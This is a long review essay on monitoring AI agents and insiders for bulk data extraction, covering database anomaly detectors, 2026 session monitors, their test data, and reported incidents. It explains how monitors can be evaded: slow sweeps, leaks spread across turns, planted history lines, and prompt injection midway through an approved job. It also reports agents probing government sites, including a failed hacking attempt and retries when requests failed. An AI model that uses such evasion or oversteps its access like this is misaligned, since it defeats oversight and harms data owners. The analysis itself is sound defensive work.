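*A Data-Centric Approach to Insider Attack Detection in Database Systems* (Mathew, Petropoulos and colleagues, 2010) argues that the wording of a database query is a poor guide to its intent. Changing one "and" to "or" can turn a narrow request into one for a large part of the table. The paper's detector therefore summarises the data each query returns. For each column of numbers, it calculates the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation, and for other columns it counts the values and the distinct values. It flags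 a query if these figures are more than three standard deviations from those of normal queries.

The test used a university's live graduate admissions database. No real harvesting queries were available, so genuine queries were altered by changing their operators and constants. The detector caught 87% of the altered queries in most versions of the test, while detectors that used only the wording of queries caught between 0% and 26%. Checking the first ten rows of each result worked as well as checking all of them, so a system could stop a suspicious query before it finished. With only the first five rows, detection fell to 13%.

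The versions that caught 87% of altered queries had a false positive rate of 15–26%, which Mathew and colleagues concede is too high. The rate applies to each query, so false alarms accumulate over a session. At 15%, an ordinary support session of 25 requests would produce almost four false alarms on average, and only about 2% of such sessions would finish without one. The detection rate is also imprecise, since the reported percentages are consistent with a test set of only about 31 altered queries.

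More importantly, the detector judges each query separately, so if the support agent often fetches pages of 50 records in its ordinary work, the detector could miss the agent fetching every record that way. Mathew and colleagues left analyzing the connections between successive queries to future work.

Khan and colleagues found that most published methods also considered only single queries. Of the 11 methods in their summary table, only three look at sequences or sets of queries, and all three came from Khan's own group. One compares short runs of consecutive queries with the runs in a log of normal use. Another tracks how often people access each record and looks for anomalies with control charts, a family of methods from factory inspection that includes the cumulative sum test. In a hospital, the charts could also reveal that a record was read unusually rarely, for example because a nurse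 had missed a patient's daily check.

The survey is brief, and its table omits some relevant work. *Detection of Temporal Insider Threats to Relational Databases* (Sallam and Bertino, 2017) describes a method that tracks how often each user accesses data and reports departures from that user's profile as they happen. *Detection of Temporal Data Ex-Filtration Threats to Relational Databases* (Sallam and Bertino, 2018) describes one that monitors single queries, sequences of queries and whole database sessions for unusually large amounts of data. The later method is much closer to what the support desk needs, because it can catch an insider who combines the results of several modest queries.

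Sallam and Bertino describe both sets of techniques as very effective. They evaluated the 2017 techniques on OLTP-Benchmark, a collection of standard test workloads for databases. These workloads are probably more regular than the work of real employees, so the techniques could produce more false alarms in an office, and even more with an agent whose next query depends on what it has just read.

Newer detectors use language models to analyse queries. *Leveraging large language models for SQL behavior-based database intrusion detection* (2025) proposes two tiers, one for outside attackers and one for insiders whose queries fall within their normal scope. Part of the system uses supervised learning, which requires examples already labelled as attacks or honest work. Public examples of insider theft were scarce when Maloof and Stephens built ELICIT, so they needed a red team. A company that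 has just installed an agent is unlikely to have examples of its own.

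## Session monitors built for AI agents, and how they were tested

In 2026, several research groups proposed monitors that read an agent's tool calls rather than an employee's database queries. Most are based on the observation that steps that look harmless individually can do harm together. This can happen in two ways, and a monitor that detects one may miss the other entirely.

In a chain, a few different calls combine to cause harm. Narayan and colleagues describe an attacker who gets a banking agent to check a balance, list the payees, add a new payee and transfer money to it. The order of the calls is essential, and the last two reveal the theft.

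In accumulation, a call that is harmless on its own does harm when repeated. The support agent reads through the customer table in 4,000 requests, each for a page of 50 records. No single call makes this theft, and the order of the calls doesn't matter.

A theft can involve both. If the agent copies the whole table and then uploads it to an outside server, the upload completes a chain of reading and sending. A monitor that looks for chains might block the upload, but only after the agent had read every record. It would also detect nothing if an agent read the whole table for an honest but badly judged task and sent nothing out.

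Papers often group the two under one name, such as "slow exfiltration". *Session Risk Memory (SRM)* (Chitan, 2026) uses that term for sessions that are actually chains of six or seven actions, in which an agent widens its queries, adds personal details, makes a copy and uploads it.

### Monitors that look for a change

ChainWatch, the unbuilt design by Narayan and colleagues, assigns each tool call to one of six stages of an attack: reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, lateral movement and exfiltration. The log doesn't include the stage, so the design infers it with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which an unseen state (here, the stage) changes over time and produces observable events (the tool calls). The monitor describes each call with 20 numbers, which represent features such as whether the call reads, writes or sends data, how sensitive its arguments look,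 and whether it passes on the result of an earlier call.

The model combines the probability that a given stage would produce such a call with the probability that this stage would follow the previous one. A file read could therefore count as routine work in one session and as escalation in another where the agent has just received text with hidden instructions.

Five rules then examine the stages of the latest ten calls. Two of them trigger critical alerts and block the pending call. One detects an agent that reads sensitive data and sends it over a network within five calls, and the other detects a change to configuration late in an attack. The remaining three rules only issue warnings, and they look for:

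- sensitive access straight after reconnaissance
- sensitive data moving across two or more servers
- a jump of two or more stages

In the banking example, adding the payee jumps from stage 2 to stage 4 and triggers a warning. The transfer triggers a critical alert, and the monitor blocks it.

The ten-call window suits short chains, and it keeps the monitor from connecting a file the agent read in the morning with an unrelated message it sends in the afternoon. It is far too short to cover a sweep, but a window of 4,000 calls would be no better, because all five rules check for particular combinations or changes of stage and none checks for repetition. One of the 20 numbers does indicate an unusually large reply, but a page of 50 records is a normal size for a reply on the support desk.

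Narayan and colleagues traced five published or illustrative attacks through the design, using feature values they chose themselves. They have not yet estimated the model's probabilities from data. In one scenario they report a critical alert, although the only rule they say would fire issues warnings. A working program would have exposed this small error. They also expect the rule about several servers to cause false alarms, since a lot of legitimate office work involves moving between services.

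Chitan's Session Risk Memory looks for a rise in risk instead of a particular sequence. It builds on ILION, a gate that gives each action four scores for how well it fits the agent's role. The worst score determines the action's risk, g, between 0 and 1. The memory then works like this:

1. During the first three actions, it estimates a baseline risk, b, for the session.
2. For each later action, it calculates the excess risk, e = max(0, g − b).
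3. It updates a running average, R = 0.75 × (previous R) + 0.25 × e.
4. It flags the session once R reaches 0.20.

Suppose the baseline is 0.1 and every action from the fourth onwards has a risk of 0.6. The excess is 0.5, so R is 0.125 after the fourth action and about 0.22 after the fifth, which is enough to flag the session. If the excess is only 0.15, R approaches 0.15 and never reaches the threshold, no matter how long the session lasts. A cumulative sum test would keep adding this excess until it raised an alarm, whereas R is a running average that gives older actions less and less weight.

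The gate rates a security analyst's ordinary actions as risky, so without the baseline subtraction an honest analyst would soon trigger an alarm. But if a sweep starts with the first call, the first three page reads set the baseline and the other 3,997 match it, so the excess stays close to zero.

The design also measures how far each action departs from the session's recent direction. Chitan gave this measure a weight of zero in the tests because ILION's encoding makes almost any two different actions look completely unrelated. A better encoding might make the measure useful for detecting chains, but it would still do little to detect a sweep, in which each page read closely resembles the one before.

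Chitan tested the system on 80 invented sessions, 40 legitimate and 40 attacks. The gate alone flagged all 40 attacks and 2 legitimate sessions, a false positive rate of 5%. Chitan reports that with the memory added, the system flagged all 40 attacks and no legitimate sessions. Because the gate had already caught every attack, the test could not show that the memory catches attacks that single-action checks miss.

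In the 16 slow-exfiltration sessions, the memory raised the alarm after an average of 5.2 actions, compared with 3.9 for the gate. The memory was faster in only three of them.

The results also don't fit the paper's stated rule, which is that the combined system blocks a session if either the gate or the memory flags it. Under that rule, adding the memory could not remove the gate's two false alarms or delay any detection, yet the paper reports both effects. The figures would make more sense if blocking had depended on the memory alone. The timing figures have a smaller discrepancy, since the paper gives an overall average of 4.45 actions, but its averages for the three kinds of attack imply about 4.8.

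Even if the zero is correct, 40 legitimate sessions are too few to show that the false positive rate is low. A monitor with a true rate of 7% would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 40 sessions. At 40 sessions a day, that monitor would give the support desk nearly three false alarms daily.

### Monitors that keep a total

An attacker can get a password from an agent a little at a time, for example by asking for one character per reply. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) proposes a monitor for this kind of accumulation, called NIMBUS. After each reply, NIMBUS estimates how many bits of information about the secret the reply reveals and adds the estimate to a total for the conversation. With a budget of 10 bits, it removes suspicious parts of a reply once the total reaches 9 and blocks the reply at 10.

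The estimate comes from a trained model that compares the reply with 17 possible sets of secrets, the real one and 16 others. The model divides its confidence among them according to how well each fits the reply. If p is the share that goes to the real one, the score is

log₂(17 × p)

If a reply reveals nothing, the share of the model's confidence placed on the real secret, p, is about 1/17, so the score is about log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If p is 1/2, the score is about 3.1 bits. If all of its confidence is on the real secret, p is 1 and the score reaches its maximum of about 4.1 bits.

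So NIMBUS needs at least three replies to reach 10 bits, even if the first reply contains the entire password. Chauhan and Revankar use two other defences for large single leaks: decoy credentials, and a classifier that reads the language model's internal activity before the model produces any text.

Chauhan and Revankar describe the score as a practical signal and claim no formal bound on leakage. The maximum per reply helps explain why they claim no bound, since a single random character from an alphabet of 64 carries 6 bits, more than NIMBUS can record for one reply. The estimation method also gives only a lower bound on the information that leaks, so an agent with a total of 8 bits may have leaked more. A guarantee would require an upper bound.

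The test used 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns each. In every conversation, four to eight of the turns each leaked a small part of a secret.

| Monitor | Conversations detected | Average turn of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the secret's exact text | 0% | – |
| Decoy credentials | 6% | – |
| Llama Guard, judging each turn separately | 12% | 18 |
| NIMBUS, budget of 10 bits | 90% | 9 |

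This is much better evidence for memory than Chitan's test, because the checks on single turns missed most of the attacks and the running total caught them. The sample is still small, so a detection rate of 45 in 50 is consistent with a true rate from about 79% to 96%, and the researchers wrote the attacks themselves. In the conversations NIMBUS missed, the attack turns came early and the conversation ended before the total reached the threshold. Starting a new conversation also resets the total unless the operator stores it, as with any budget that covers only one session.

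Chauhan and Revankar report no false blocks, but the legitimate material they describe is a set of 1,000 prompts, not long conversations, where small errors can add up. If NIMBUS overestimated leakage by an average of 0.05 bits a turn, an innocent conversation would use up the budget after 200 turns.

NIMBUS would not detect a sweep of the support table, because it measures what the agent's replies reveal about a credential. An agent could read 200,000 customer records and reply "done" without revealing anything about a credential. The prototype also doesn't examine the data an agent puts into its tool calls, an omission Chauhan and Revankar call a severe blind spot. Extending the method to customer records would be awkward, because a support agent is supposed to reveal some of them in its replies to the customers concerned.

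A monitor can also add up uncertainty. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that forbids its agent from sending an outside service anything derived from messages about a particular client. A classifier reads two messages and estimates a 45% chance that the first concerns the client and a 25% chance that the second does. If the monitor applies a 50% cut-off to each message separately, both pass and the agent may send a summary of them.

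The chance that at least one message concerns the client is higher, about 59% if the two are independent, and it could be as high as 70% if they never both concern the client. Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate an upper limit on this chance that holds however the uncertain facts are related, and the monitor blocks the action if the limit is too high. Their caution is sensible because a classifier that misreads one message may well misread a similar one.

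A total of this kind grows with repetition even when the work is honest. Suppose each of the 130 log entries in the billing example has a 1% chance of containing something the agent must not send out. The chance that at least one does is 73% if the entries are independent, and the upper limit without that assumption is 100%. A monitor with any reasonable threshold would stop the agent from sending a report based on all 130 entries, although each entry is very probably harmless. Better classifiers would reduce the problem. With a 0.1% chance per entry, the upper limit falls to 13%.

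### Rules and labels that use the session's history

A company can also write down what must never happen in a session and have a program check the log. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested rules written in a formal logic that can refer to earlier events and elapsed time. They replayed recorded runs from existing collections through MonPoly, an established log-checking program. No agent ran during the test, so the results show what the rules would have flagged but not how an agent would have reacted to being blocked.

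The five general rules each require approval before a risky type of action: deleting something, disabling a protection, making a payment, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo, a collection of tests in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. They flagged 71.8% of the attacks in STAC, a collection of harmful chains. In about half of AgentDojo's successful attacks, a rule fired early enough to prevent the final harmful call.

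But the rules also flagged 36 of 123 benign AgentDojo runs, or 29.3%. In the banking tests, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of benign runs, because benign banking tasks also involve payments. AgentDojo contains no approvals, so the payment rule's condition "without an earlier approval" was always true and the rule flagged every payment. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same results, so the test provides little evidence about the value of using a session's history.

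A more specific rule did use the history, flagging a payment only if the payee had not appeared in the account data the agent had seen earlier. On the same banking runs, it flagged 24% of benign runs, compared with 44% for the general payment rule, but detection fell from 79% to 70%. That comparison included only 25 benign runs, but the drop in benign runs flagged was also clear across 700 benign banking runs pooled from many models.

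An attacker who can write to the history can mislead a monitor. When the researchers added a line that made the attacker's account look like an existing payee, 94% of the alarms disappeared. They then changed the rule to use only answers to lookups the agent had made, and the planted line no longer removed any alarms. The support desk's monitor should therefore take customer numbers from the database's replies, not from the text of a ticket.

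None of the general rules could detect a sweep, because the program that prepares the log discards calls that only read data. The log would be empty even after 4,000 page reads. The logic does support rules that count events. In a separate demonstration on invented logs, Kekatos and colleagues used MonPoly to flag the third use of a device within six hours. A company could limit record lookups in the same way if it kept the reads and their times in the log.

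*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a much simpler memory. The system labels data as Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted. The session takes the highest label of anything the agent has read, so its label never goes down. In one example, an agent reads public documents and then queries employees' salaries, which raises the session to Confidential. When the agent later tries to upload a file to the cloud, the system blocks the upload and ends the session.

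This would catch an agent that reads a secret file and sends data out 50 calls later, which ChainWatch's five-call limit would miss. But it doesn't measure accumulation, because the label records the highest sensitivity level the agent has read, not how much it has read. If customer records are Confidential, the first record raises the session's label and the next 199,999 leave it unchanged, so the company can't tell from the label whether the agent has read one record or all of them.

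The older research on aggregation suggests a remedy. Just as an agency could classify a complete telephone book more highly than its entries, the company could raise a session's label from Confidential to Restricted once the session has accessed 500 customers' records. The system would then have to count distinct records, and someone would still have to choose the threshold.

Labels can also prevent ordinary work. Before a session starts, the system checks whether the policies for its tools are compatible. Schneider and colleagues applied this check to every combination in a catalogue of 16 policies for 32 tools. The strict mode rejected 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of groups of three, and the looser mode rejected 42.5% and 60.5%. The combinations weren't attacks, so these figures are not detection rates, and they depend on how the catalogue labels its tools. The only evidence for the part of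 the system that runs during a session is three worked examples.

In that catalogue, both modes reject a database tool together with an email tool, but a support agent would need both to look up a complaint and answer it. Schneider and colleagues argue that blocking too much is the better mistake, because people can correct an overly strict policy but can't take back a leak. That is true of a single blocked session, but a company whose support agent can't email anyone would probably lower the labels or exempt the tool, and so lose the protection.

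### Models that judge the whole session

Rules and formulas can detect only what their designers anticipated. A language model that reads the whole record of a session could in principle notice anything that looks wrong, including an agent that has read far more than its task required, but it can miss important details in a long record. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with two models. The first condenses the record into 16 vectors, or lists of numbers. The second uses both the full record and the vectors to estimate the probability that the session was unsafe.

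The table compares the accuracy of TRACE with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the same language model further on labelled sessions. In these results, both are built on Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model.

| Test collection | Ordinary fine-tuning | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| ASSEBench | 80.2% | 91.6% |
| Pre-Ex-Bench | 90.5% | 92.1% |
| R-Judge | 92.4% | 93.4% |

The advantage is large on ASSEBench and slight on the other two. Hong and colleagues attribute the small gain on R-Judge to its short records, which average two or three turns. The vectors do seem to help, because accuracy on ASSEBench fell to 70.8% when the researchers replaced the learned inputs that produce them with random ones.

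Accuracy combines false alarms and missed attacks, so a company can't use it to work out how many safe sessions the system would interrupt. In another run on ASSEBench with a smaller model, about 16% of the sessions that TRACE flagged were safe.

Hong and colleagues describe three reasons why judges miss danger in long records:

- The evidence is sparse, as when a few late remarks in a long medical discussion reveal that someone wants to fake a fever.
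- It is delayed, so that an early clue makes sense only after a much later step.
- It is compositional, with harmless parts that become dangerous in combination.

The last of these is close to a chain, but none of them quite describes a sweep. In a sweep, the judge can see every page the agent reads and has to realise that there are too many of them.

The test of long records has the same limitation. As the text grew from nothing to more than 8,000 words, TRACE's safety score on a collection called LongSafety fell only from about 79% to 76%, while the score of MAGE, a rival monitor that keeps notes during the session, fell from about 78% to 55%. The researchers lengthened the text by dividing documents into paragraphs of about 100 words and adding them in order from most to least relevant. The result suggests that TRACE can retain evidence as less relevant text is added, but it doesn't show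 that TRACE can estimate a total from thousands of similar entries.

A full sweep would also produce far more text than a judge of this kind can read at once. If each customer record takes up 100 tokens, the replies would total 20 million tokens. A company could instead give the judge the task, a shortened list of calls and a count of distinct records computed by an ordinary program. The judge would then only have to decide whether 3,000 customers is a plausible number for the task, and it might do that quite well.

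Another obstacle is that TRACE condenses a complete record, and Hong and colleagues leave sessions in progress to future work. A verdict on the support agent's 67-minute sweep would therefore come too late to prevent any of it. People also can't read the 16 vectors, so an analyst who received an alarm would have little help finding its cause.

### What the test data leave out

The results above come from collections that differ widely in size but mostly contain short sessions.

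| Collection | Size | Content | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chitan's test | 80 sessions | Invented office work, half of it attacks | 6–7 actions |
| Chauhan and Revankar's test | 50 conversations | Invented leaks of credentials | 20 turns |
| AgentDojo, the part that Kekatos and colleagues analysed in detail | 6,803 runs | Banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, nearly all with planted instructions | One user message |
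| STAC | 483 chains | Tool calls that become harmful in combination | 2.6 user messages on average |
| R-Judge | About 570 records | Safe and unsafe agent behaviour in everyday settings | 2–3 turns |
| ASSEBench | 2,293 records | 15 types of risk in 29 settings | Several turns |
| LongSafety | 1,543 cases | Long texts with a safety problem | 5,424 words on average |

None of the papers discussed here reports testing its monitor on a long run of nearly identical reads. Wu's sequence of 100 queries for FactGate comes closer, but Wu designed it to test a ledger. The support desk therefore can't use the good detection rates for chains to estimate how often a monitor would notice a sweep.

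The records also lack timing information that a sweep detector needs. Kekatos and colleagues checked AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge and found the order of the calls but no real times in any of them. Without real times, nobody can calculate records per minute, so the data can't be used to try out a cumulative sum test or any rate limit.

Approvals are almost as scarce. They appear as explicit events in none of the AgentDojo runs, 1.2% of the STAC chains and 0.4% of the R-Judge records. AgentDojo has none because the user writes one message at the start and can't approve anything later. The researchers compared this with τ-bench, a collection of 1,980 airline and retail runs in which the agent must ask the user before it changes anything. In 52.5% of those runs, the user gave explicit permission before a change. Test designers can therefore include approvals if they let the user take part, but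 τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't measure detection.

Kekatos and colleagues propose that future collections record 12 fields for every event, including the time, the session, the approval and the object of the action. These fields would help a great deal, but to detect bulk extraction, the log must also identify every record an action reads. A page read returns 50 records, so a monitor could not count distinct records if the log identified only one object.

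A useful collection would also need legitimate sessions that run as long as the thefts, such as migrations, backups and large billing investigations. If all the legitimate sessions were short, a monitor could get a perfect score by flagging every long one.

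## Telling legitimate bulk work from extraction

Some legitimate jobs involve reading every customer record. A company that changes its database supplier, for example, has to move all 200,000 records. The table lists common kinds of bulk work and the evidence each should leave.

| Job | What it reads | Where the data should go | What should exist afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration | Every field of every record, once | The new system | A matching table there |
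| Backup | Every record, perhaps nightly | Protected storage | A copy that someone can restore |
| Search indexing | The text of every record, then any changes | The search server | A working search |
| Audit | Every record or a large sample | The auditor's working papers | A list of errors |
| Reporting | A few fields of every record | A manager's report | Totals that others can check |
| Research | Some records from many tables or websites | The answer | An answer with its sources |

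Migration, backup and indexing require no judgement about individual records, so a language model doesn't have to read them. An agent can start an ordinary program that copies the table, then check that it finished, without any customer data passing through the model. An auditor's agent may have to read the records itself, for instance to decide whether "J. Smith" and "John Smyth" at one address are the same customer. A research agent nearly always has to, because each finding affects where it looks next. If the company moves its routine copying to ordinary programs, most of the remaining long agent sessions will be audits and research.

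### Two agents with the same access log

Suppose an auditor's agent reads all 200,000 records in order of customer number, as fast as its limits allow, to look for duplicate accounts. The next day, a thief's agent uses the same service account to read the same records in the same order at the same pace, so the two access logs differ only by date.

A monitor that receives only the access log is equally likely to flag either session, even if it makes some decisions at random, because its input is the same for both. Over many such pairs, its detection rate therefore equals its false positive rate. A monitor that catches 90% of these thefts also flags 90% of these audits. A larger model or more training data wouldn't help, because nothing in the log distinguishes the two sessions.

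A similar limit applies when thefts and audits produce similar but not identical logs. Suppose that, for any set of possible logs, a theft is at most 10 percentage points more likely than an audit to produce a log in that set. The logs a monitor flags are one such set, so a monitor that flags 1% of audits can flag at most 11% of thefts.

Real thieves are often less careful than this. The attacker who stole Cloudflare's data looked up the system's request limits a few days before the export. An auditor might have no reason to do that, and a company should use any such difference it can find. But a thief's agent and an auditor's agent can produce matching logs even when no one is trying to imitate an audit. If both run on the same model and use the same lookup tool, an instruction to go through every customer record will probably make both page through the table the same way.

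The company needs facts from outside the access log to tell such sessions apart. It can find out what the task was for, who approved it, where the data went and whether anyone used it.

### Purpose, approval, destination and use

A declared purpose is a statement of what data a task needs and why, approved before the work starts. For the audit, it might list the customer table, the name and address fields, two hours on Tuesday morning, a folder in the finance department for the results, and the manager who wants them. The monitor compares each session with the declarations on file. The thief's agent has none, so its sweep stands out even though its log looks the same as the audit's. Declarations also prevent many false alarms.

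But a thief can also claim to be doing an audit. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) reports that an attacker who took 195 million citizens' records presented the requests to Claude as legitimate bug-bounty work, meaning authorised searches for security flaws. This deceived the AI model, and it could also deceive a busy manager. The person who wants the data usually also writes the reason for wanting it, so an approval gives little protection unless the approver checks that reason with somebody else. A call to the finance manager who supposedly ordered the audit would expose an invented one, but not a real auditor who intends to keep a copy.

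An honest job can also exceed its approval. Suppose the company approves an audit of 2,000 customers. The agent finds wrong addresses in 60 records, suspects a fault that affects every customer, and reads the other 198,000 records. The purpose is still honest, and a careful human auditor might want to do the same. The monitor can catch this only if the approval stated the limit of 2,000, so a declaration like "audit the customer data" wouldn't help. A budget tied to the task, as in FactGate, would stop the agent at 2,000 and let the manager decide about the rest. But a manager who gets such requests every day may start approving them without reading them.

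Detection is harder when someone misleads the agent partway through a permitted job. For example, an agent with permission to audit a whole table reaches record 90,000, where a customer's message contains hidden instructions to send the records to an outside address. The agent follows them but keeps reading in the same order, so the data's destination changes while the access log looks the same. The purpose and approval on file are still genuine. In an ordinary support session, a sudden increase in reading could reveal the attack, but this agent was already approved to read every record. It would be safest to let the session send data only to the approved folder, because a monitor might notice the transfer too late.

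Checking the destination doesn't prevent an approved copy from leaving the company later. Suppose a company builds a search index, the data goes to its own search server as declared, and the search works. Three months later, an employee exports the index and takes it to a competitor. Everything the company checked during indexing was true. To catch the theft, it has to protect the index as another copy of the customer table, with the same read limits. The counter must also recognise customer 9182 in the index as customer 9182 in the table, or it will keep two partial totals for the same person. Deleting unneeded copies would leave fewer places to watch.

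Evidence that an agent used the data for its stated task is a weaker sign of legitimate work than it seems, because a thief could deliver a perfect report and still keep the records. A manager can pick 50 customers at random and confirm that the audit report treats them correctly, which is good evidence that an audit took place but doesn't rule out theft. The check is more informative when it fails. If an agent reads the whole table and no report, index or backup ever appears, the company should ask why.

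### Reasons already on file

A support desk can't write and approve a declaration for every lookup, but the company's other records already contain the reason for many of them.

Hospitals have a similar problem. They let many employees open almost any patient's record, because staff change departments often and a wrongly refused request could harm a patient. Asking employees to type in a reason each time would be a heavy burden. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) proposed that a program look for the reason in the hospital's database by searching for a path from the patient to the employee who opened the record. If Dr Dave opened Alice's record, an appointment between them would explain it, but her appointment with someone else would not, because nothing in it leads to Dr Dave.

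The idea was tested on a week's log from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients.

| Accesses examined | Reasons considered | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| All accesses in the week | The patient had an appointment, visit or document with that employee, or the employee had opened the record before | 90% |
| An employee's first access to a patient's record | The patient had an appointment, visit or document with that employee | About 11% |
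| All accesses on the seventh day | The reasons in the first row, plus appointments, visits and documents with close colleagues | Over 94% |

Most accesses were repeats, and the program counted an earlier access as the reason for a later one, which inflated the 90% figure. The program could explain few first accesses because an appointment usually lists the doctor but not the nurse. To fill this gap, Fabbri and LeFevre inferred groups of colleagues from the first six days of the log by finding employees who opened the same patients' records.

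Adding groups could also produce false explanations. To measure this, the researchers mixed the real log with an equal number of fake accesses that paired employees and patients at random. With groups of the size they recommend, more than 90% of the explained accesses were real. But random pairings don't test for an employee who snoops on a patient in their own ward, and the program would probably explain that access too.

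If 6% of a week's accesses were unexplained, the hospital would have about 270,000 to examine. Many would be innocent accesses left unexplained because the researchers had only part of the hospital's data. They had to add laboratory, medication and radiology records after finding that many of the unexplained accesses came from departments that seldom have appointments with patients. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) identifies limited context in the logs and a focus on single providers as general weaknesses of early research in this area.

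On the support desk, a valid reason would be a path from the customer to the session's ticket. The 130 log entries in the billing example have one because they share an error code with a payment in the ticket. The company could count only the records without such a path and stop a session after, say, 20 of them. The billing investigation would pass, but a sweep would exceed the limit on its first page.

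The company would have to change the hospital's rules somewhat. It should not accept an earlier access as a reason for a new one, because an unexplained lookup today would then justify another tomorrow. The reasons must also come from records the agent cannot write, because an agent that can open tickets could create its own reasons. Unlike a busy nurse, the agent could easily type a reason for every lookup, but the company would still have to check each one, because a language model can write a plausible reason for looking up any customer.

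None of this separates the auditor from a thief who takes over the auditor's job, because a registered audit of the whole table gives a reason for all 200,000 lookups, whoever makes them. Fabbri and LeFevre found a milder form of the problem when they treated all the hospital's employees as one group. The program then explained 81% of first accesses on the seventh day, but it could link any employee to any patient who had an appointment.

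### Tools that return more than the task needs

A legitimate session can also retrieve more data than its task requires because of how its tools are designed. If a lookup tool returns the full customer record, an agent that needs only a phone number also receives the address and payment history. The agent may then pass on the extra data.

*AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this data over-exposure. In its example, a user asks an agent to email the date and amount of a payment to an auditor. The file tool returns the entire transaction record, and the agent also sends the card number and security code. Those two items are over-exposed under the paper's definition, which covers any data that the agent retrieved and sent to an outside party, except what the user meant to send or the receiving tool needed to do its work.

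AgentRaft, which Lin and colleagues published in March 2026, is a program that tests an agent for this fault before anyone relies on it:

1. It maps which tools can pass data to which others, and lists every path from a tool that reads private data to one that sends data out.
2. For each path, it writes five requests that call for only some of the fields in the test data.
3. It runs the agent and tracks the other fields through its tool calls.
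4. Three language models vote on whether each field that the agent sent was necessary.

The test found over-exposure on 347 of 608 paths (57%), counting any path with at least one request that led to over-exposure. The share of requests was lower, at 1,158 of 3,035 (38%). In those 1,158 requests, 1,803 of the 2,756 fields the agents sent (65%) were unnecessary. The paper sometimes presents the 65% as a share of everything transmitted, but its table counts only the requests that led to over-exposure, so the overall share was probably lower.

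In one sample, GPT-4.1 alone wrongly flagged 32 of 94 necessary fields, while the three models voting together wrongly flagged 4 of 95. The sample came from requests where AgentRaft had already found over-exposure, so it gives little information about cases AgentRaft missed entirely.

The rates may not apply to commercial agents. Lin and colleagues collected 6,675 tools from a public marketplace, but they tested four agents they had built themselves, with 121 functions in total. A language model generated the private data.

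Narrower tools would be the most useful remedy for the support company. If the auditor's agent needs names and addresses, its tool should return only those two fields, which will make any session that obtains payment histories easier to question. However, AgentRaft would not catch a dishonest user, because its definition of over-exposure excludes everything the user meant to send. Under that definition, a thief who asked the agent to email the whole customer table to a private address would cause no over-exposure.

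### Research agents on public websites

Visitors to a public website usually don't declare a purpose that its owner could compare with the log. On 17 June 2026, AI agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site that publishes civil-rights statistics on schools, according to *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). Transluce, an AI research laboratory, published the report on 30 September. The data were public, and the researchers found no instance of the agents gaining access to anything non-public. The activity also included a rudimentary attempt to hack the site, which failed.

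The agents were apparently looking for school statistics to answer a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark for agents that search the web. The question asks which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying in 2017–18. The codes in the requests match that year, the four states and the measure of bullying. In principle, eight figures would be enough, two for each state. The agents made some of the extra requests to work out the site's codes, often trying the numbers in order. So even an apparently honest research task can produce sequential reading that a monitor might mistake for extraction.

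The total is hard to interpret because nobody outside the operator knows how many agents took part or how many times each tried the question. 2,000 attempts at 100 requests each would produce the same total. The number of requests also doesn't show how many different figures the agents obtained.

The evidence suggests that at least some of the agents were OpenAI's, but it isn't conclusive. More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those used combinations of codes that fit the benchmark question. But the tagged requests were only about 5% of the total, and anyone can write such a tag. In Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026), Transluce describes the agents as "appearing to originate from OpenAI", and the Education Department reports no evidence of any effect on its website or databases. According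 to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, OpenAI confirmed incidents involving the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission but was still investigating the Education Department one.

The agents sent their requests through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on demand, so the requests would have reached the department's server as visits from the archive. The department could have noticed a surge in those visits, but it could not have used network addresses to tell the agents' sessions apart. Blocking the archive would also have shut out its ordinary users. Cable and colleagues could study the requests months later because the archive had kept them. But its records didn't include the agents' instructions, so the researchers had to infer the purpose of the requests from the codes.

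The origins of a second case from the same months are even less certain. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* describes independent researcher Rowan Howard-Jones's analysis of activity on UNCTADstat, a United Nations site for trade and development statistics. Between 13 April and 19 June 2026, agents made more than 16,000 scans of the site through Urlquery, a service that opens web addresses in an isolated browser. That averages about 235 a day, far fewer than the Education Department's site received in one day. When ordinary requests failed, the agents tried other ways to get the public data.

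Howard-Jones considers it "highly likely" that OpenAI operated the agents, partly because some requests carried labels such as "CHATGPTTEST1". OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had offered the UN a briefing, but it has not confirmed that the agents were its. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI AI agents bombarded UN website with 16,000 queries* adds that Howard-Jones could not fully establish what the agents' tasks were. He assumes someone was collecting data automatically or testing how well models find public information.

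OpenAI says most of the activity it has reviewed so far, across all the sites involved, was routine research on public web pages. The company can check this against its agents' instructions, but the site owners must either trust the company or infer the purpose from the traffic. Fakti.bg quotes the company as saying it is extending its review to lower-risk cases, "including sending excessive numbers of queries to sites".

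When a complete copy of the data would harm nobody, the owner's main concerns are server load and attempts to get around its rules. A statistics office could reduce the load by offering the whole dataset as one download, with a list of its codes. An agent looking for eight figures could then find them without trying thousands of addresses, if it had a tool that could open the file.

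## False alarms against missed extraction

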